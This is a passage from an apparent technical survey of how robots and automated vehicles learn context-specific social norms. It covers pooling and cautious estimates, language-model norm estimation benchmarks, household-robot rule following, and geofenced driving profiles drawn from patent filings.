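With the squared-error loss from the café example, this penalty reproduces partial pooling exactly if ρ = s²/(n t²), which is 4 for four visitors and 0.25 for 64. ρ should therefore shrink as a context gains data, and a model that uses the same ρ for every context will pool its best-recorded contexts too much or its sparse ones too little.

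In the main test, a drone had to fly to a goal without hitting obstacles. It trained on 50 layouts and received one demonstration for each of 10 new ones.

| Method | Reached the goal safely | Hit an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Priors for reward and cost | 96% | 2% |
| Ordinary pretraining on all layouts | 71% | 11% |
| No prior | 62% | 16% |
| Prior for reward only | 45% | 33% |

The poor result in the last row suggests that a norm model needs a prior for what people avoid as well as for what they want. However, avoiding obstacles is the same rule in every layout, so these tasks have more in common with each other than a library and a party do.

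Liu and Zhu also prove a bound on the error in a new task. The bound grows with the distance between the expert's behavior there and experts' behavior in the training tasks, so it gives little assurance for a funeral if the training data comes from cafés. Measuring that distance also takes data on behavior in the new context, which a sparse context lacks.

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) describes a method that infers a hidden context variable from a single demonstration and adapts the reward to it. A robot could use such a method after watching one person in an unfamiliar place, but that person might be one of the few who break the norm there.

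### Cautious estimates

The best single estimate of a norm is often a poor constraint, because if the uncertainty is symmetric, the true norm is stricter than the mean estimate half of the time. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the mean also does not reflect how many demonstrations support it.

Their method estimates a probability distribution over the share of people who would judge a course of action safe. For 90 percent confidence, it uses the distribution's 10 percent quantile, which the true share exceeds with 90 percent probability. The resulting constraint is at least as strict as the true one with the chosen confidence, and it loosens as demonstrations accumulate.

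Suppose that people who leave their ringers on in the café consider this acceptable. After four visitors, the mean estimate of the share who do so is 0.26, but the 10 percent quantile is only 0.15, assuming roughly normal uncertainty. After 64 visitors, the mean is 0.44 and the quantile is 0.38, so cautiously using the quantile instead of the mean makes much less difference.

Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks. At 70 percent confidence, four of the five robots ended up breaking the true constraint in fewer than 30 percent of training runs. This is encouraging but does not confirm the 70 percent figure, because the share of runs that break the true constraint is not the same as the probability that the learned constraint is too lenient. When they varied the confidence level from 30 to 90 percent for one walking robot, higher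 confidence led to fewer violations but less reward.

The same method can show whether there is enough data. A developer sets a confidence level and a minimum reward, and the algorithm finds the best policy under the cautious constraint. If that policy's reward is below the minimum, the developer needs more demonstrations or has to accept a lower confidence level. A company could run this check for each context to decide where to record demonstrations next.

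A still stricter approach treats everything unfamiliar as unsafe. Liu and colleagues describe a method by Lindner and colleagues in which a policy is safe only if its average behavior is a mixture of what the demonstrators did. If one person in a waiting room never talks and another talks for a fifth of the time, the robot may talk for a tenth of the time but not for a third. With few demonstrations, this rules out many harmless acts.

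A cautious estimate also cannot fully correct for pooling with the wrong contexts. For the funeral, the cautious estimate of the share who silence their phones is 0.95 instead of 0.84, which is much closer to the true 0.99 but still too low. The method was supposed to be at least as strict as the true norm with 90 percent confidence, but that confidence holds only on average over contexts like those in the data.

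### When to ask or abstain

A robot should ask about a norm when its uncertainty is large enough to change its decision. Suppose it would gain 1.5 units of reward by leaving its alert sound on in the café. After four visitors, the 90 percent interval for the penalty runs from 0.4 to 2.1. The gain lies inside that interval, so an answer could change what the robot does. After 64 visitors, the interval runs from −0.1 to 0.5, so the robot can leave the sound on without asking. If the gain were only 0.2, the robot could turn the sound off after four visitors without asking.

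Asking a question can also disturb the people the norm protects. If nobody is available or a question would be rude, the robot can abstain and leave the sound off. This works when there is a harmless default. A car in moving traffic often has none, because stopping on a fast road is dangerous, so a developer has to decide whether the car has enough information about an area before it drives there.

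The interval is informative only if the context resembles those in the data. If a robot is in a kind of place that matches no branch of its tree, it should therefore ask or abstain, even if the interval is narrow.

### Choosing a regional model or adapting one

When a company with driving models for several regions enters a new region where it has little data, it can use the most suitable existing model or adapt its planner with local data. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *To Route or to Adapt?*, using a planner with a shared component and four regional experts, trained on two university campuses, a suburb and a test site. They evaluated it on three new areas in Japan: a research campus, a suburban district and an open park.

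The measure is lateral offset, the farthest a planned path moves sideways from the initial direction of the lane within eight seconds. Always using the geographically nearest expert gave an average offset of 13.7 m. None of eight ways of choosing among or weighting the experts did better, and six did significantly worse. A perfect selector, which picked the expert with the lowest offset in every scene, would have reduced the average by only 0.9 m.

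Distance is a poor measure of which contexts are similar, at least for these experts. The nearest expert was the best single expert in all three regions, but this was probably a coincidence. In two further regions another expert did better, and in one of those the nearest was the worst of the four. Mixing the experts' parameters by distance did not help on average.

Fine-tuning helped much more. The researchers trained the planner on 20 scenes from the suburban district, mixed with 200 from the original regions, and the average offset on separate test scenes fell from 12.4 m with the nearest expert to 6.9 m. The old scenes mainly helped preserve what the planner had already learned. Without them or another safeguard against forgetting, the offsets in the four original regions rose by a combined 17 to 38 m, compared with 0.9 m when they were included. The section on automated vehicles covers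 how AnyD handles cities with unequal amounts of data.

These offsets come from open-loop tests, which score a planned path without having the car drive it. Offset is also a crude measure, since a car that correctly follows a bend has a large offset and one that hardly moves has almost none. Two other adaptation methods achieved low offsets with useless plans, one of which covered only 12 m in eight seconds.

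A closed-loop test, in which the simulated car drives and other traffic reacts, gave worse results. Li and colleagues used nuPlan, a dataset and simulator covering four cities, to fine-tune a planner on three cities and test it in the fourth. In Singapore, the open-loop offset fell from 8.6 m to 5.6 m, but the closed-loop score dropped from 0.858 to 0.598, and the score for staying on the drivable area fell from 0.97 to 0.76. Closed-loop scores fell in all four cities, so a lower offset is not evidence of better driving. The result does not show that fine-tuning on 20 local scenes would also fail, because this planner had no data from the city it was tested in.

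The study supports only the narrow conclusion that choosing among a few existing experts helps little when none of them suits the new place. It provides even less evidence about social norms, because the 20 local scenes contained no other road users and the planner learned from a reward that people had designed, not from local drivers. The study did not test whether 20 local recordings would be enough to learn how drivers treat a waiting pedestrian.

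### Adapting to a city from its map

A city without recorded driving may still have a detailed map. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani et al., 2026) presents NOMAD, a method that trains a driving policy for such a city using its map, speed limits and traffic density. NOMAD starts with a policy that imitates human drivers in another city, then builds a simulator of the new city and fills it with cars that each follow a copy of this policy. The cars practice by driving among each other, and each gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.

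A penalty keeps the new policy close to the original one. It works like the pull toward m in partial pooling, but it pulls toward one other city instead of an average. Cars that learned only from practice, without the imitation policy, reached their goals almost every time but drove less like people.

The main test moved a policy from Boston to Singapore, where people drive on the left. Realism measures how closely the policy's driving matches that of local drivers on features such as speed, acceleration and the time left before a collision.

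| Policy | Reached the goal | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Boston policy, unchanged | 42% | 0.68 |
| Imitation of 3,200 Singapore scenarios | 55% | 0.70 |
| NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.76–0.77 |
| Recorded human driving, replayed | 88% | 0.81 |

The ranges for NOMAD cover versions that trade off success and realism differently. Because these results are closed-loop, they are stronger evidence of better driving than the offsets in Li and colleagues' study. The same kind of practice on Boston's roads helped much less in Singapore, so the local map was important. A policy that combined practice with the 3,200 Singapore recordings was only modestly better than NOMAD.

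Most of the improvement came from cars staying on the road. The share of runs in which a car left the road fell from 36.0 to 0.9 percent, while the share with a collision fell from 3.9 to 0.7 percent. In the main evaluation, every moving vehicle followed the same policy, so the cars did not have to interact with Singapore's drivers.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a map does not capture local driving culture and social conventions. Their realism score does not directly assess signals, horn use or courtesy gestures. The reward contains nothing about courtesy, and the penalty favors the original city's habits. A policy from Boston would therefore probably keep Boston's customs about letting others merge, unless they caused collisions or kept cars from reaching their goals. To learn Singapore's merging customs, a developer would need recordings of local drivers or other information about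 what people there expect.

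## Language models as a source of context-specific norms

Even where nobody has recorded how people behave, a language model may have learned something about their norms from text. A developer can ask it how acceptable an act is in a given context and use the answer in place of the missing demonstrations, for instance as the average m in partial pooling. This requires up to three abilities, and a model can have one without the others:

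- knowing the norm of a context that someone names
- recognizing which context it is in
- following a norm that someone states, even if it differs from the usual one

A robot at a funeral has to recognize that the gathering is a funeral and know that mourners silence their phones. If the family wants music and loud stories instead of quiet, the robot has to follow their wishes.

### Norms of settings

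Language models are good at estimating norms for everyday settings in the United States. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* compares four models with the 555 Americans who rated 37 behaviors in 15 situations. The researchers asked each model to estimate the average American rating of every combination of behavior and situation on a scale from 0 to 9. They then measured how far each model's estimates and each participant's own ratings were from the true averages.

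| Model | Average error | Participants it outperformed | The same, with estimates rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because participants could only answer in whole numbers. The models still had an advantage, since they predicted the average while participants gave their own opinions. In a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), 320 people estimated the same norms, and the six models were still clearly better at it than the average person.

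A developer can survey several people, however, so outperforming individuals is a weak test. The survey's averages had a median standard error of 0.32 with about 40 ratings each, which implies that single ratings have a standard deviation of about 2. If the errors are roughly normal, GPT-4.5's estimate is about as accurate as the average of six people's ratings. In partial pooling, it should therefore count about as much as six local ratings, which helps in a setting with no ratings but adds little in one with a hundred.

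Some of the errors would matter if a robot relied on these ratings. All four models rated mumbling at the movies 2 to 3 points too low, perhaps because "mumble" sounds negative, even though mumbling is the considerate way to talk there. Three of the four also underestimated how acceptable it is to read in church, possibly because they didn't link "read" to hymns or scripture.

The models tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging their estimates improves accuracy very little. An individual person's estimate is much less accurate than a model's, but people's errors differ from each other and from the models'. In the follow-up, combinations of human and model estimates were more accurate than either alone. A developer who already has one model's estimate will therefore probably gain more from asking a few people than from asking another model.

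### Differences between societies

Models are much worse at estimating how norms differ between societies. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models to estimate the average rating of each of the 150 scenarios in each of the 90 societies in the Global Study of Everyday Norms. They then compared the estimates with the survey results.

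The "spread" column in the table below gives the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies, divided by that of the survey's averages. A value of 1 would mean the model's estimates vary across societies as much as the survey's averages do. The next column shows how well the model identifies which societies are more accepting of a given scenario. The last column shows how well it identifies which scenarios are more acceptable within a given society.

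| Model | Spread between societies | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

Based on the squared correlations, the estimates account for 69 to 76 percent of the variation across scenarios but only 5 to 11 percent across societies. Societies mostly rank the scenarios in the same order, so a model that gave the same sensible ranking for all 90 societies would predict the variation across scenarios well but none of the variation across societies.

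Sampling noise in the survey explains little of why the correlations across societies are weak. They were still only 0.26 to 0.40 after Eriksson and colleagues corrected for noise in both the survey and the models' answers. Within a society, the models spread their ratings across scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people did, so they don't understate all differences.

A developer might want to correct GPT-5's estimates by doubling the differences between societies, but this would make them worse. Take a scenario with GPT-5's average figures, a spread of 0.49 and a correlation of 0.27, and set the variance between societies to 1. The expected squared error, after removing any overall bias, is then:

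- ignoring the society: 1
- using GPT-5's differences as they are: 1 + 0.49² − 2 × 0.27 × 0.49 = 0.98
- stretching them to the full spread: 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.27 = 1.46

The best correction is to multiply the differences by 0.27/0.49, or 0.55, which makes them even smaller and reduces the error to 0.93. The model mainly lacks information about which societies differ, and rescaling can't supply that.

Accuracy depends heavily on the behavior. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models generally did better on behaviors that people find vulgar, perhaps because people write about those differences more often. This is a drawback for a norm model that takes the setting as input, because judgments of vulgarity depend much less on the setting than judgments of inconsiderateness do.

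The advantage over individual people also disappears in many societies. On average, GPT-5 came closer to a society's averages than 55 percent of its respondents did, but this share ranged from 5 percent in one society to 94 percent in another. A model's results on Americans are therefore weak evidence of how it will do elsewhere.

When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, Australia was closest and the United States second. But these default answers were not especially close to Americans' actual survey responses, and the United States ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies in similarity. A developer who leaves out the country therefore gets something like the model's estimate for the United States, which may itself be inaccurate.

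In a test on 16 societies, prompting in the local language raised the correlation across societies by 0.04 to 0.12 and removed 22 to 69 percent of the shortfall in spread. But language is only a rough cue to the society. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the measured differences between them, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

Language models are no more reliable at estimating how norms change over time. Four models estimated ratings in 26 societies for the present and for twenty years earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right for 65 percent of scenarios, and the other three models did so for 46 to 52 percent. Always guessing that a norm had become more permissive would have been right 56 percent of the time.

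The survey's reliance on students probably doesn't explain the result, because asking GPT-5 specifically about university students raised the correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30. Even an accurate national average hides disagreement, and *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) found signs of substantial variation within countries. For now, it is reasonable to use a language model to estimate differences between settings and local ratings to estimate differences between societies.

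### Recognizing the context

In the tests so far, the researchers named the context, but a robot may have to work it out from its camera images. *GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tests this with 5,053 multiple-choice questions about driving scenes in six countries. The questions never name the country, so a model has to infer it from clues such as road signs, license plates and lane markings. The country matters because drivers in the United States and China may usually turn right at a red light after yielding, whereas turning on red is generally prohibited in Japan, Britain and Singapore.

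The researchers identified questions that depend on local rules by keeping each scene fixed and substituting other countries' rules. This check and basic quality filtering reduced about 17,000 candidate questions to 5,800, and a final check of the answers removed several hundred more. The questions cover four tasks: perceiving the scene, predicting what will happen, planning what to do, and a "region" task about local rules that the image may not show.

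The researchers tested seven open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. InternVL3-8B scored highest without extra help, at 61.0 percent overall. The table shows its accuracy on two of the tasks, with and without the relevant local rule in the prompt.

| Country | Perception | Perception, rule given | Region | Region, rule given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.3% | 73.7% | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| India | 87.3% | 86.3% | 43.3% | 68.6% |
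| Japan | 17.6% | 95.8% | 27.1% | 50.5% |
| Singapore | 80.1% | 83.3% | 33.3% | 58.6% |
| United Kingdom | 84.2% | 84.6% | 33.8% | 62.4% |
| United States | 93.4% | 94.9% | 39.0% | 63.3% |

The model's 17.6 percent for perception in Japan is below the 25 percent expected from guessing randomly among four options, so the model was probably applying another country's conventions. Japan's stop sign, for instance, is an upside-down triangle, which means "yield" in many other countries. When the prompt included the relevant rule, the model answered 95.8 percent of these questions correctly, and overall accuracy rose to 77.2 percent. Asking the model to reason step by step without the rule lowered overall accuracy to 57.4 percent, so the improvement came from the rule.

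The models often recognized the country but didn't know its rule. Ma and colleagues sorted a sample of errors by hand into misidentified countries and missing rules. For InternVL3-8B, missing rules accounted for 84 percent of the errors in Japan and 77 percent in India. In one case, the model correctly identified four countries from clues such as Chinese license plates and Indian auto-rickshaws, but described the school warning sign as a yellow diamond in all four, which was wrong in three.

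The score also reflects more than visual recognition. InternVL3-8B answered 48.5 percent of the questions correctly without any image, partly because a cautious option such as slowing down is often right. A real car can identify the country more simply from satellite positioning, so visual recognition matters more for contexts that a map may not record, such as temporary road works or a crowd leaving a school.

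Giving the model the wrong rule eliminated the benefit.

| Task | Relevant rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 88.3% | 62.7% |
| Prediction | 75.8% | 59.8% |
| Planning | 81.2% | 65.2% |
| Region | 61.2% | 39.8% |

Accuracy with the wrong rule, weighted by the number of questions, was about 57 percent, roughly the same as when the model reasoned without any rule. The wrong rules came from other sections of the same country's handbook, so many were irrelevant, such as a parking rule for a question about a crosswalk. A rule from the wrong country could do more harm, because it would address the right situation but give the wrong answer. For example, a model told that drivers may turn on red might do so in Japan.

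### Training local rules into a model

Supplying the right rule at every moment requires a system that finds it. Ma and colleagues instead trained the rules into the model with a method called DriveOPD, in which one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the image, the question and the country's traffic handbook, with the country's name replaced by "this country". The student receives only the image and the question. Training repeats three steps:

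1. The student writes an answer.
2. At each word of that answer, the teacher calculates how probable each possible next word is, given the handbook.
3. The algorithm adjusts the student to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The loss is the average over the answer's T words of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

Loss = (1/T) Σₜ Σ_w P_teacher(w) ln( P_teacher(w) / P_student(w) )

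Suppose that at a red light in Japan, the teacher gives "wait" a probability of 0.9 and "turn" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.15, and it falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. Because the student generates the answers, training corrects the mistakes it makes. The teacher stays fixed during training.

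After training, InternVL3-8B answered 77.3 percent of the questions correctly without a rule in the prompt, about as many as the original model did with one. Its accuracy on perception in Japan rose from 17.6 to 94.1 percent, but in China it fell from 75.3 to 66.8 percent. The researchers trained and tested it on the same 5,053 questions, so although the training didn't use the correct answers, the result doesn't show that the model would apply the rules to new scenes.

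The trained model also relied less on the rule in its prompt. When that rule was wrong, its accuracy on the region task fell only from 67.1 to 62.9 percent. This helps when the system retrieves the wrong rule, but it could be a drawback when a city changes its law and the prompt is more up to date than the training data.

The method also needs a written handbook, which exists for traffic law but not for many customs, such as how drivers let each other merge. Someone would have to write these customs down first, and Eriksson and colleagues' results suggest that a local person should do this rather than a language model.

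### Following a stated norm

If people state their norms, current models can usually follow them. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models as the controllers of a simulated household robot. The benchmark has 750 scored episodes, 100 of which concern context-specific norms in a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year. The robot receives the household's rules, such as serving elders before children.

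Six recent models passed between 77 and 87 percent of these 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 did best, while the older GPT-4o passed only 37 percent. Some failures had causes other than misunderstanding a norm. For example, GPT-4o often wrote a reply without using the command that makes the robot speak, so the residents heard nothing.

A model could pass these episodes just because it already knows Korean customs. Kim and colleagues therefore reversed the rules in 11 episodes, for instance by requiring the robot to serve children before elders. They gave the reversed episodes to models that had passed the original versions.

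| Model | Passed original rules | Also passed reversed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 57 | 56 |

In the one failure, Gemini 4 Argon reached its call limit by searching its memory repeatedly, so there is no evidence that it preferred the usual custom. In another episode, GPT-5.6 Sol gave an elder an object with both hands when the household's rule called for it, but with one hand when the rule was reversed.

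This is strong evidence that the models can put a stated rule above a familiar custom. But the test included only cases in which the model had already succeeded under the original rule, so 56 out of 57 is not an overall success rate. The rules were also explicit and came from a single household. Using norms that nobody states is harder. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) tests whether models can use norms about tasks such as tidying and serving to work out which object a speaker means. Even the strongest models had trouble doing this consistently.

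In a sparse context, asking the people there for their rules and giving those rules to the model is better than asking the model to guess them. A host could tell the robot in two sentences what guests should do with their shoes. The robot might otherwise need dozens of demonstrations to learn this.

### What a misread context costs

A norm model given the wrong context label can do worse than one that doesn't use context. In the earlier example, a robot that mistakes the library for a party would talk loudly on 90 percent of its visits instead of 2 percent. With the pooled cost, it would do so on 46 percent.

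The log-likelihood shows how many such mistakes a conditioned model can afford. The average loss per visit (the negative log-likelihood) is 0.21 with the correct label, 2.89 with the wrong one and 0.69 with the pooled cost. If the label is wrong for a share e of visits in each setting, the conditioned model is better as long as

0.21 (1 − e) + 2.89 e < 0.69

This holds while e is below about 18 percent. When norms differ more between contexts, a correct label helps more and a wrong one does more harm.

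The model can avoid much of this loss by using probabilities instead of a single label. If it gives a place a 70 percent chance of being a library, it can predict that 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 90 = 28 percent of visitors talk loudly. When it can't distinguish the places at all, this method gives the pooled prediction of 46 percent. On average, the model does no worse than the pooled one if its probabilities are accurate.

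A robot can do more harm by mistaking a strict context for a lenient one than by making the opposite mistake. Someone can ask a robot to speak up if it whispers at a party, but it can't undo the disturbance of shouting during a memorial service. A single accuracy figure for context recognition counts both mistakes together, so developers should measure the first kind separately.

### Acting with low confidence

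One way to act under uncertainty is to average the costs. With the earlier costs of 3.89 for loud talk in a library and −2.20 at a party, a robot that assigns probability q to the library expects a cost of

3.89 q − 2.20 (1 − q)

If talking loudly brings one unit of reward, the robot will do it whenever q is below 0.53. It would therefore talk loudly in a place with a 50 percent chance of being a library. This may be acceptable for a mild norm, but not for one whose violation does lasting harm.

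A stricter rule is to respect the limit on cost in every reasonably likely context, such as those with a probability of at least 5 percent. The robot then stays quiet until it is more than 95 percent sure that it isn't in a library. This works only if some act is acceptable in all the likely contexts. A man who can't tell whether a building is a church or a synagogue has no such option if he goes in, because covering his head is wrong in one and leaving it bare is wrong in the other. He can wait outside, look for more clues or ask.

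LUDIUS has a rule for ambiguous instructions that would also suit uncertain norms. The robot may either ask first or make one low-risk, reversible attempt. If someone corrects it, it must undo the attempt and do what the person wants. It must always ask before throwing something away, changing a device's settings or touching anything private. If the robot is unsure whether a setting calls for quiet, it could start by speaking softly, because it can easily raise its voice later.

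Any such rule needs a trustworthy measure of confidence, and a model's consistency isn't one. In Eriksson and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the most repeatable estimates of differences between societies, with a reliability of 0.94 out of 1, but its estimates had the lowest correlation with the survey. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that an answer is right, because models share many errors. Developers should instead compare a model's stated confidence with how often people in similar contexts confirm its answers.

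### Acting when contexts overlap

A party in a library is a different problem. The robot may be certain about both the party and the library, so more evidence about the place won't help it decide which norm to follow. The linear map from contexts to costs would give loud talk an intermediate cost, but a moderately loud voice may disturb the readers and still be too quiet for the guests.

The robot should first look for an act that both norms allow. In one LUDIUS example, a resident asks for the news at 11:10 p.m., although the household bans speakers after 10. The robot should turn on the television with captions and no sound. At the library party, it could lead the guests to a separate room before announcing the food.

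If no act satisfies both norms, the robot can prioritize the norm whose violation would do more harm or be harder to undo. It should also tell the people affected about the conflict. In another LUDIUS example, one resident wants the living room cooled, but another resident is sitting there with a cold and has asked for no air conditioning. The robot should explain the problem and offer to cool the first resident's own room.

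Current models have difficulty with such conflicts. The six recent models passed only 62 to 77 percent of the episodes in which a request affects several people, and each scored lower on these than on any other part of the benchmark. These episodes test competing wishes and beliefs rather than overlapping settings, so they are only indirect evidence about the library party. Until models improve, a robot that can't find an act acceptable to both sides should ask someone with authority over the place, such as the librarian, and speak quietly until it gets an answer.

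## Location-based behavior profiles for autonomous vehicles

A car in moving traffic usually has nobody to ask which norm to follow, so developers can prepare its local behavior in advance. A behavior profile is a stored set of driving parameters or model weights that a vehicle applies inside a mapped boundary, called a geofence. The context variable z is the area the car is in, which the car determines from satellite positioning and a map.

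### What changes at a boundary

Crossing a geofence can change three things:

- permission: whether the car may drive there at all
- law: which traffic rules apply
- habit: what local drivers usually do and expect, whether or not the law agrees

Whether an automated vehicle is permitted to drive somewhere depends on its operational design domain, the declared conditions, including the geographic area, in which it is meant to drive. Companies and regulators set this domain and legislatures write the law, so developers can look up both. Only local driving habits have to be learned from demonstrations. Permission, law and habit can also have different geographic boundaries. A city's traffic rules stop at the city limits, a habit may fade out over many miles, and permission can end at a freeway on-ramp.

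Turning right on a red light is mainly a matter of law. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning to Drive Anywhere* that a model that makes this turn in San Francisco would break a ban if it did the same in New York City. Recordings of drivers are a poor way to learn where the turn is legal, because some drivers wait where it is allowed and others turn where it is banned. Habit matters only where the turn is allowed, because drivers there are not required to turn but the driver behind may expect them to.

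The "Pittsburgh left" is a habit in which a driver waiting to turn left goes first when the light turns green, ahead of the oncoming traffic that ordinarily has the right of way. Zhu and colleagues warn that an autonomous car that doesn't account for this habit would repeatedly accelerate at the green light and then have to brake.

The car needs one setting for whether it expects other drivers to turn first and another for whether it turns first itself. Expecting the turn makes the car safer wherever the habit is common, but that doesn't mean the car should copy it.

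| | Right turn on red | Pittsburgh left |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | may the car use this intersection? | may the car use this intersection? |
| Law | legal in San Francisco, banned in New York City | the turning driver must yield |
| Habit, as a prediction | will the driver behind expect the car to turn? | will the oncoming driver turn first? |
| Habit, as a model to copy | how promptly to turn where it is legal | whether to turn first |

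### Collecting local driving

Patent filings describe how engineers would build such profiles, but do not show that any car on the road uses one. *Safe And Scalable Model For Culturally Sensitive Driving By Automated Vehicles* (Weast, Alvarez and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed. It is an application by Mobileye, a driving-technology company that belonged to Intel. A follow-up application was still under examination in May 2026, according to Prosecution Insights' *Safe and Scalable Model for Culturally Sensitive Driving by Automated Vehicles*.

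Weast and colleagues would collect data from insurers, roadside equipment and potentially millions of vehicles that people already drive. The data would show how fast drivers accelerate after a green light, how long they wait at a stop sign, how many seconds they take to change lanes and how much room they leave for cyclists. Developers would then not have to send a test fleet to each new city for months.

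The application also gives a reason not to let the car learn from live traffic. People who recognize an automated car may take advantage of it by cutting in front of it or stepping into its path more often than they would with a human driver. A car that learned from these encounters would form an inaccurate model of how people behave around human drivers.

*Geofenced AI controlled vehicle dynamics* (2023), US patent 11,724,697, describes a similar system. The patent database Trea lists Toyota's North American engineering company as the owner. A second patent with the same title followed in 2025. The 2023 patent includes drivers' "propensity to run traffic lights" among the things roadside sensors could measure in each region. This is useful for predicting what other drivers will do, but a car should not copy the behavior.

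### Estimating the parameters

Three parameters cover much of what people notice about a local driving style:

- Following gap: the distance to the car ahead divided by speed. A car 24 m behind another at 20 m/s has a gap of 1.2 seconds.
- Yielding: the share of drivers who stop for a waiting pedestrian. The logit choice model from the library example turns this share into a cost of driving on.
- Merging: the smallest gap in traffic that drivers usually accept, estimated by comparing the gaps they took with those they let pass.

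Such parameters differ between countries. In *Cross-cultural analysis of car-following dynamics*, a common car-following model calibrated on American data did much worse on data from elsewhere. Drivers in the Chinese recordings kept the shortest distances in every scenario, but they had a long time to collision, around 16 seconds, because they drove at nearly the same speed as the car ahead. Time to collision is the distance to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A profile that copied only these drivers' short distances could be dangerous in a car that matches speeds less well.

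Recordings also contain unsafe driving, and Weast and colleagues propose a filter for it. Their model predicts where a driver will be at each future moment, and a separate safety model gives each recorded state a weight between 0 and 1, with lower weights for more dangerous states. The training loss is

Loss = average of weight × (predicted position − actual position)²

The filter's effect on a following gap can be calculated with the same kind of loss. Suppose 70 of 100 drivers keep a gap of 1.6 seconds and 30 keep a dangerous 0.8 seconds. With equal weights, the best single estimate is the mean, 1.36 seconds. If each dangerous driver gets a weight of 0.2 and the others keep a weight of 1, the estimate rises to 1.54 seconds. It reaches 1.6 seconds only if the dangerous drivers get no weight.

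The filter also misses illegal behavior that the safety model doesn't flag as dangerous, such as rolling slowly through a stop sign on an empty street. The application therefore includes a separate step that compares local behavior with the traffic rules.

### Storing profiles by area

The filings differ in how finely they divide the map and in what they store for each area. The most recent, *Learning Driving Behavior Control Parameters Using Machine Learning Models* (2026), describes neural networks trained on recordings sorted by area, driving style or both. The networks output control parameters for a city, and the car's motion planner uses them.

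| Filing | Area | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Weast and colleagues | road segment | a model of each maneuver, such as keeping or changing lanes |
| US 11,724,697 | geofenced region | a style from "sedate" to "hyper-aggressive", or individual settings |
| 2026 filing | city | control parameters for the motion planner |

Mobileye's design stores the models in a graph. Each road segment is a node with links to the maneuvers that drivers perform there, and links between maneuvers give the probability that one follows another. In one example, a driver staying in lane has a 10 percent chance of cutting in to the left next. The database can also hold separate versions of the models for different times of day, days of the week and weather conditions.

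Assigning a region a single style label takes far less data than modeling each road segment, but it groups habits that may vary separately. In the Toyota patent, an "aggressive" profile means both shorter following distances and bolder lane changes. Drivers in a given city might merge boldly but keep their distance on the highway. Models for each road segment avoid this problem but run short of data, as in the earlier example of 2,000 rooms.

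### Loading a profile

In the Toyota patent, the car monitors its position, checks whether it has entered a geofence, looks for a profile that suits its equipment and applies the settings it can use. The profile can come from the car's storage or from a server. A person in the car can override the profile by choosing another driving mode.

If the new area has no profile, the car continues in its normal mode, which under the patent can mean its current settings. A car that leaves a "hyper-aggressive" region for one without a profile could therefore keep driving aggressively. It would be safer for the car to return to a cautious default whenever it leaves a region.

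The patent also suggests choosing a profile by the owner's place of residence or "home base". In Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, this turns location from a condition (where a norm applies) into an attribute (whom it applies to). A visitor's car from a city of aggressive drivers would then drive aggressively in a quiet village, which defeats the purpose of following local norms.

### Smoothing the change

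A sudden change of profile can itself be dangerous. Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s and the following gap changes from 2.0 to 1.2 seconds at the boundary. The car is then 16 m too far back and might accelerate hard to catch up. If it spreads the change over 20 seconds, it has to drive only 0.8 m/s faster than the car ahead:

gap after t seconds = 2.0 − 0.8 × t/20

Legal rules can't be blended this way, because a car is either permitted to turn on red or it isn't. If the speed limit drops from 20 to 14 m/s, the car has to reach the lower speed by the boundary, so at a gentle braking rate of 1 m/s² it must start slowing 102 m before it. When the limit rises, the car has to cross the boundary before speeding up.

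Roads that run along a boundary cause another problem, because small positioning errors could make the car switch back and forth between profiles. When the profiles differ in local driving habits, the car can wait until it is well inside the new area before switching. When they differ in laws, the car has to know which side it is on. Until it does, it can follow the stricter of the two rules if they are compatible.

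### AnyD

A developer can train one network that takes the location as an input, rather than store a separate profile for each area. Zhu and colleagues did this in 2023 with AnyD, which learned from recordings in ten American cities and Singapore. The model imitates drivers directly rather than learning a cost function.

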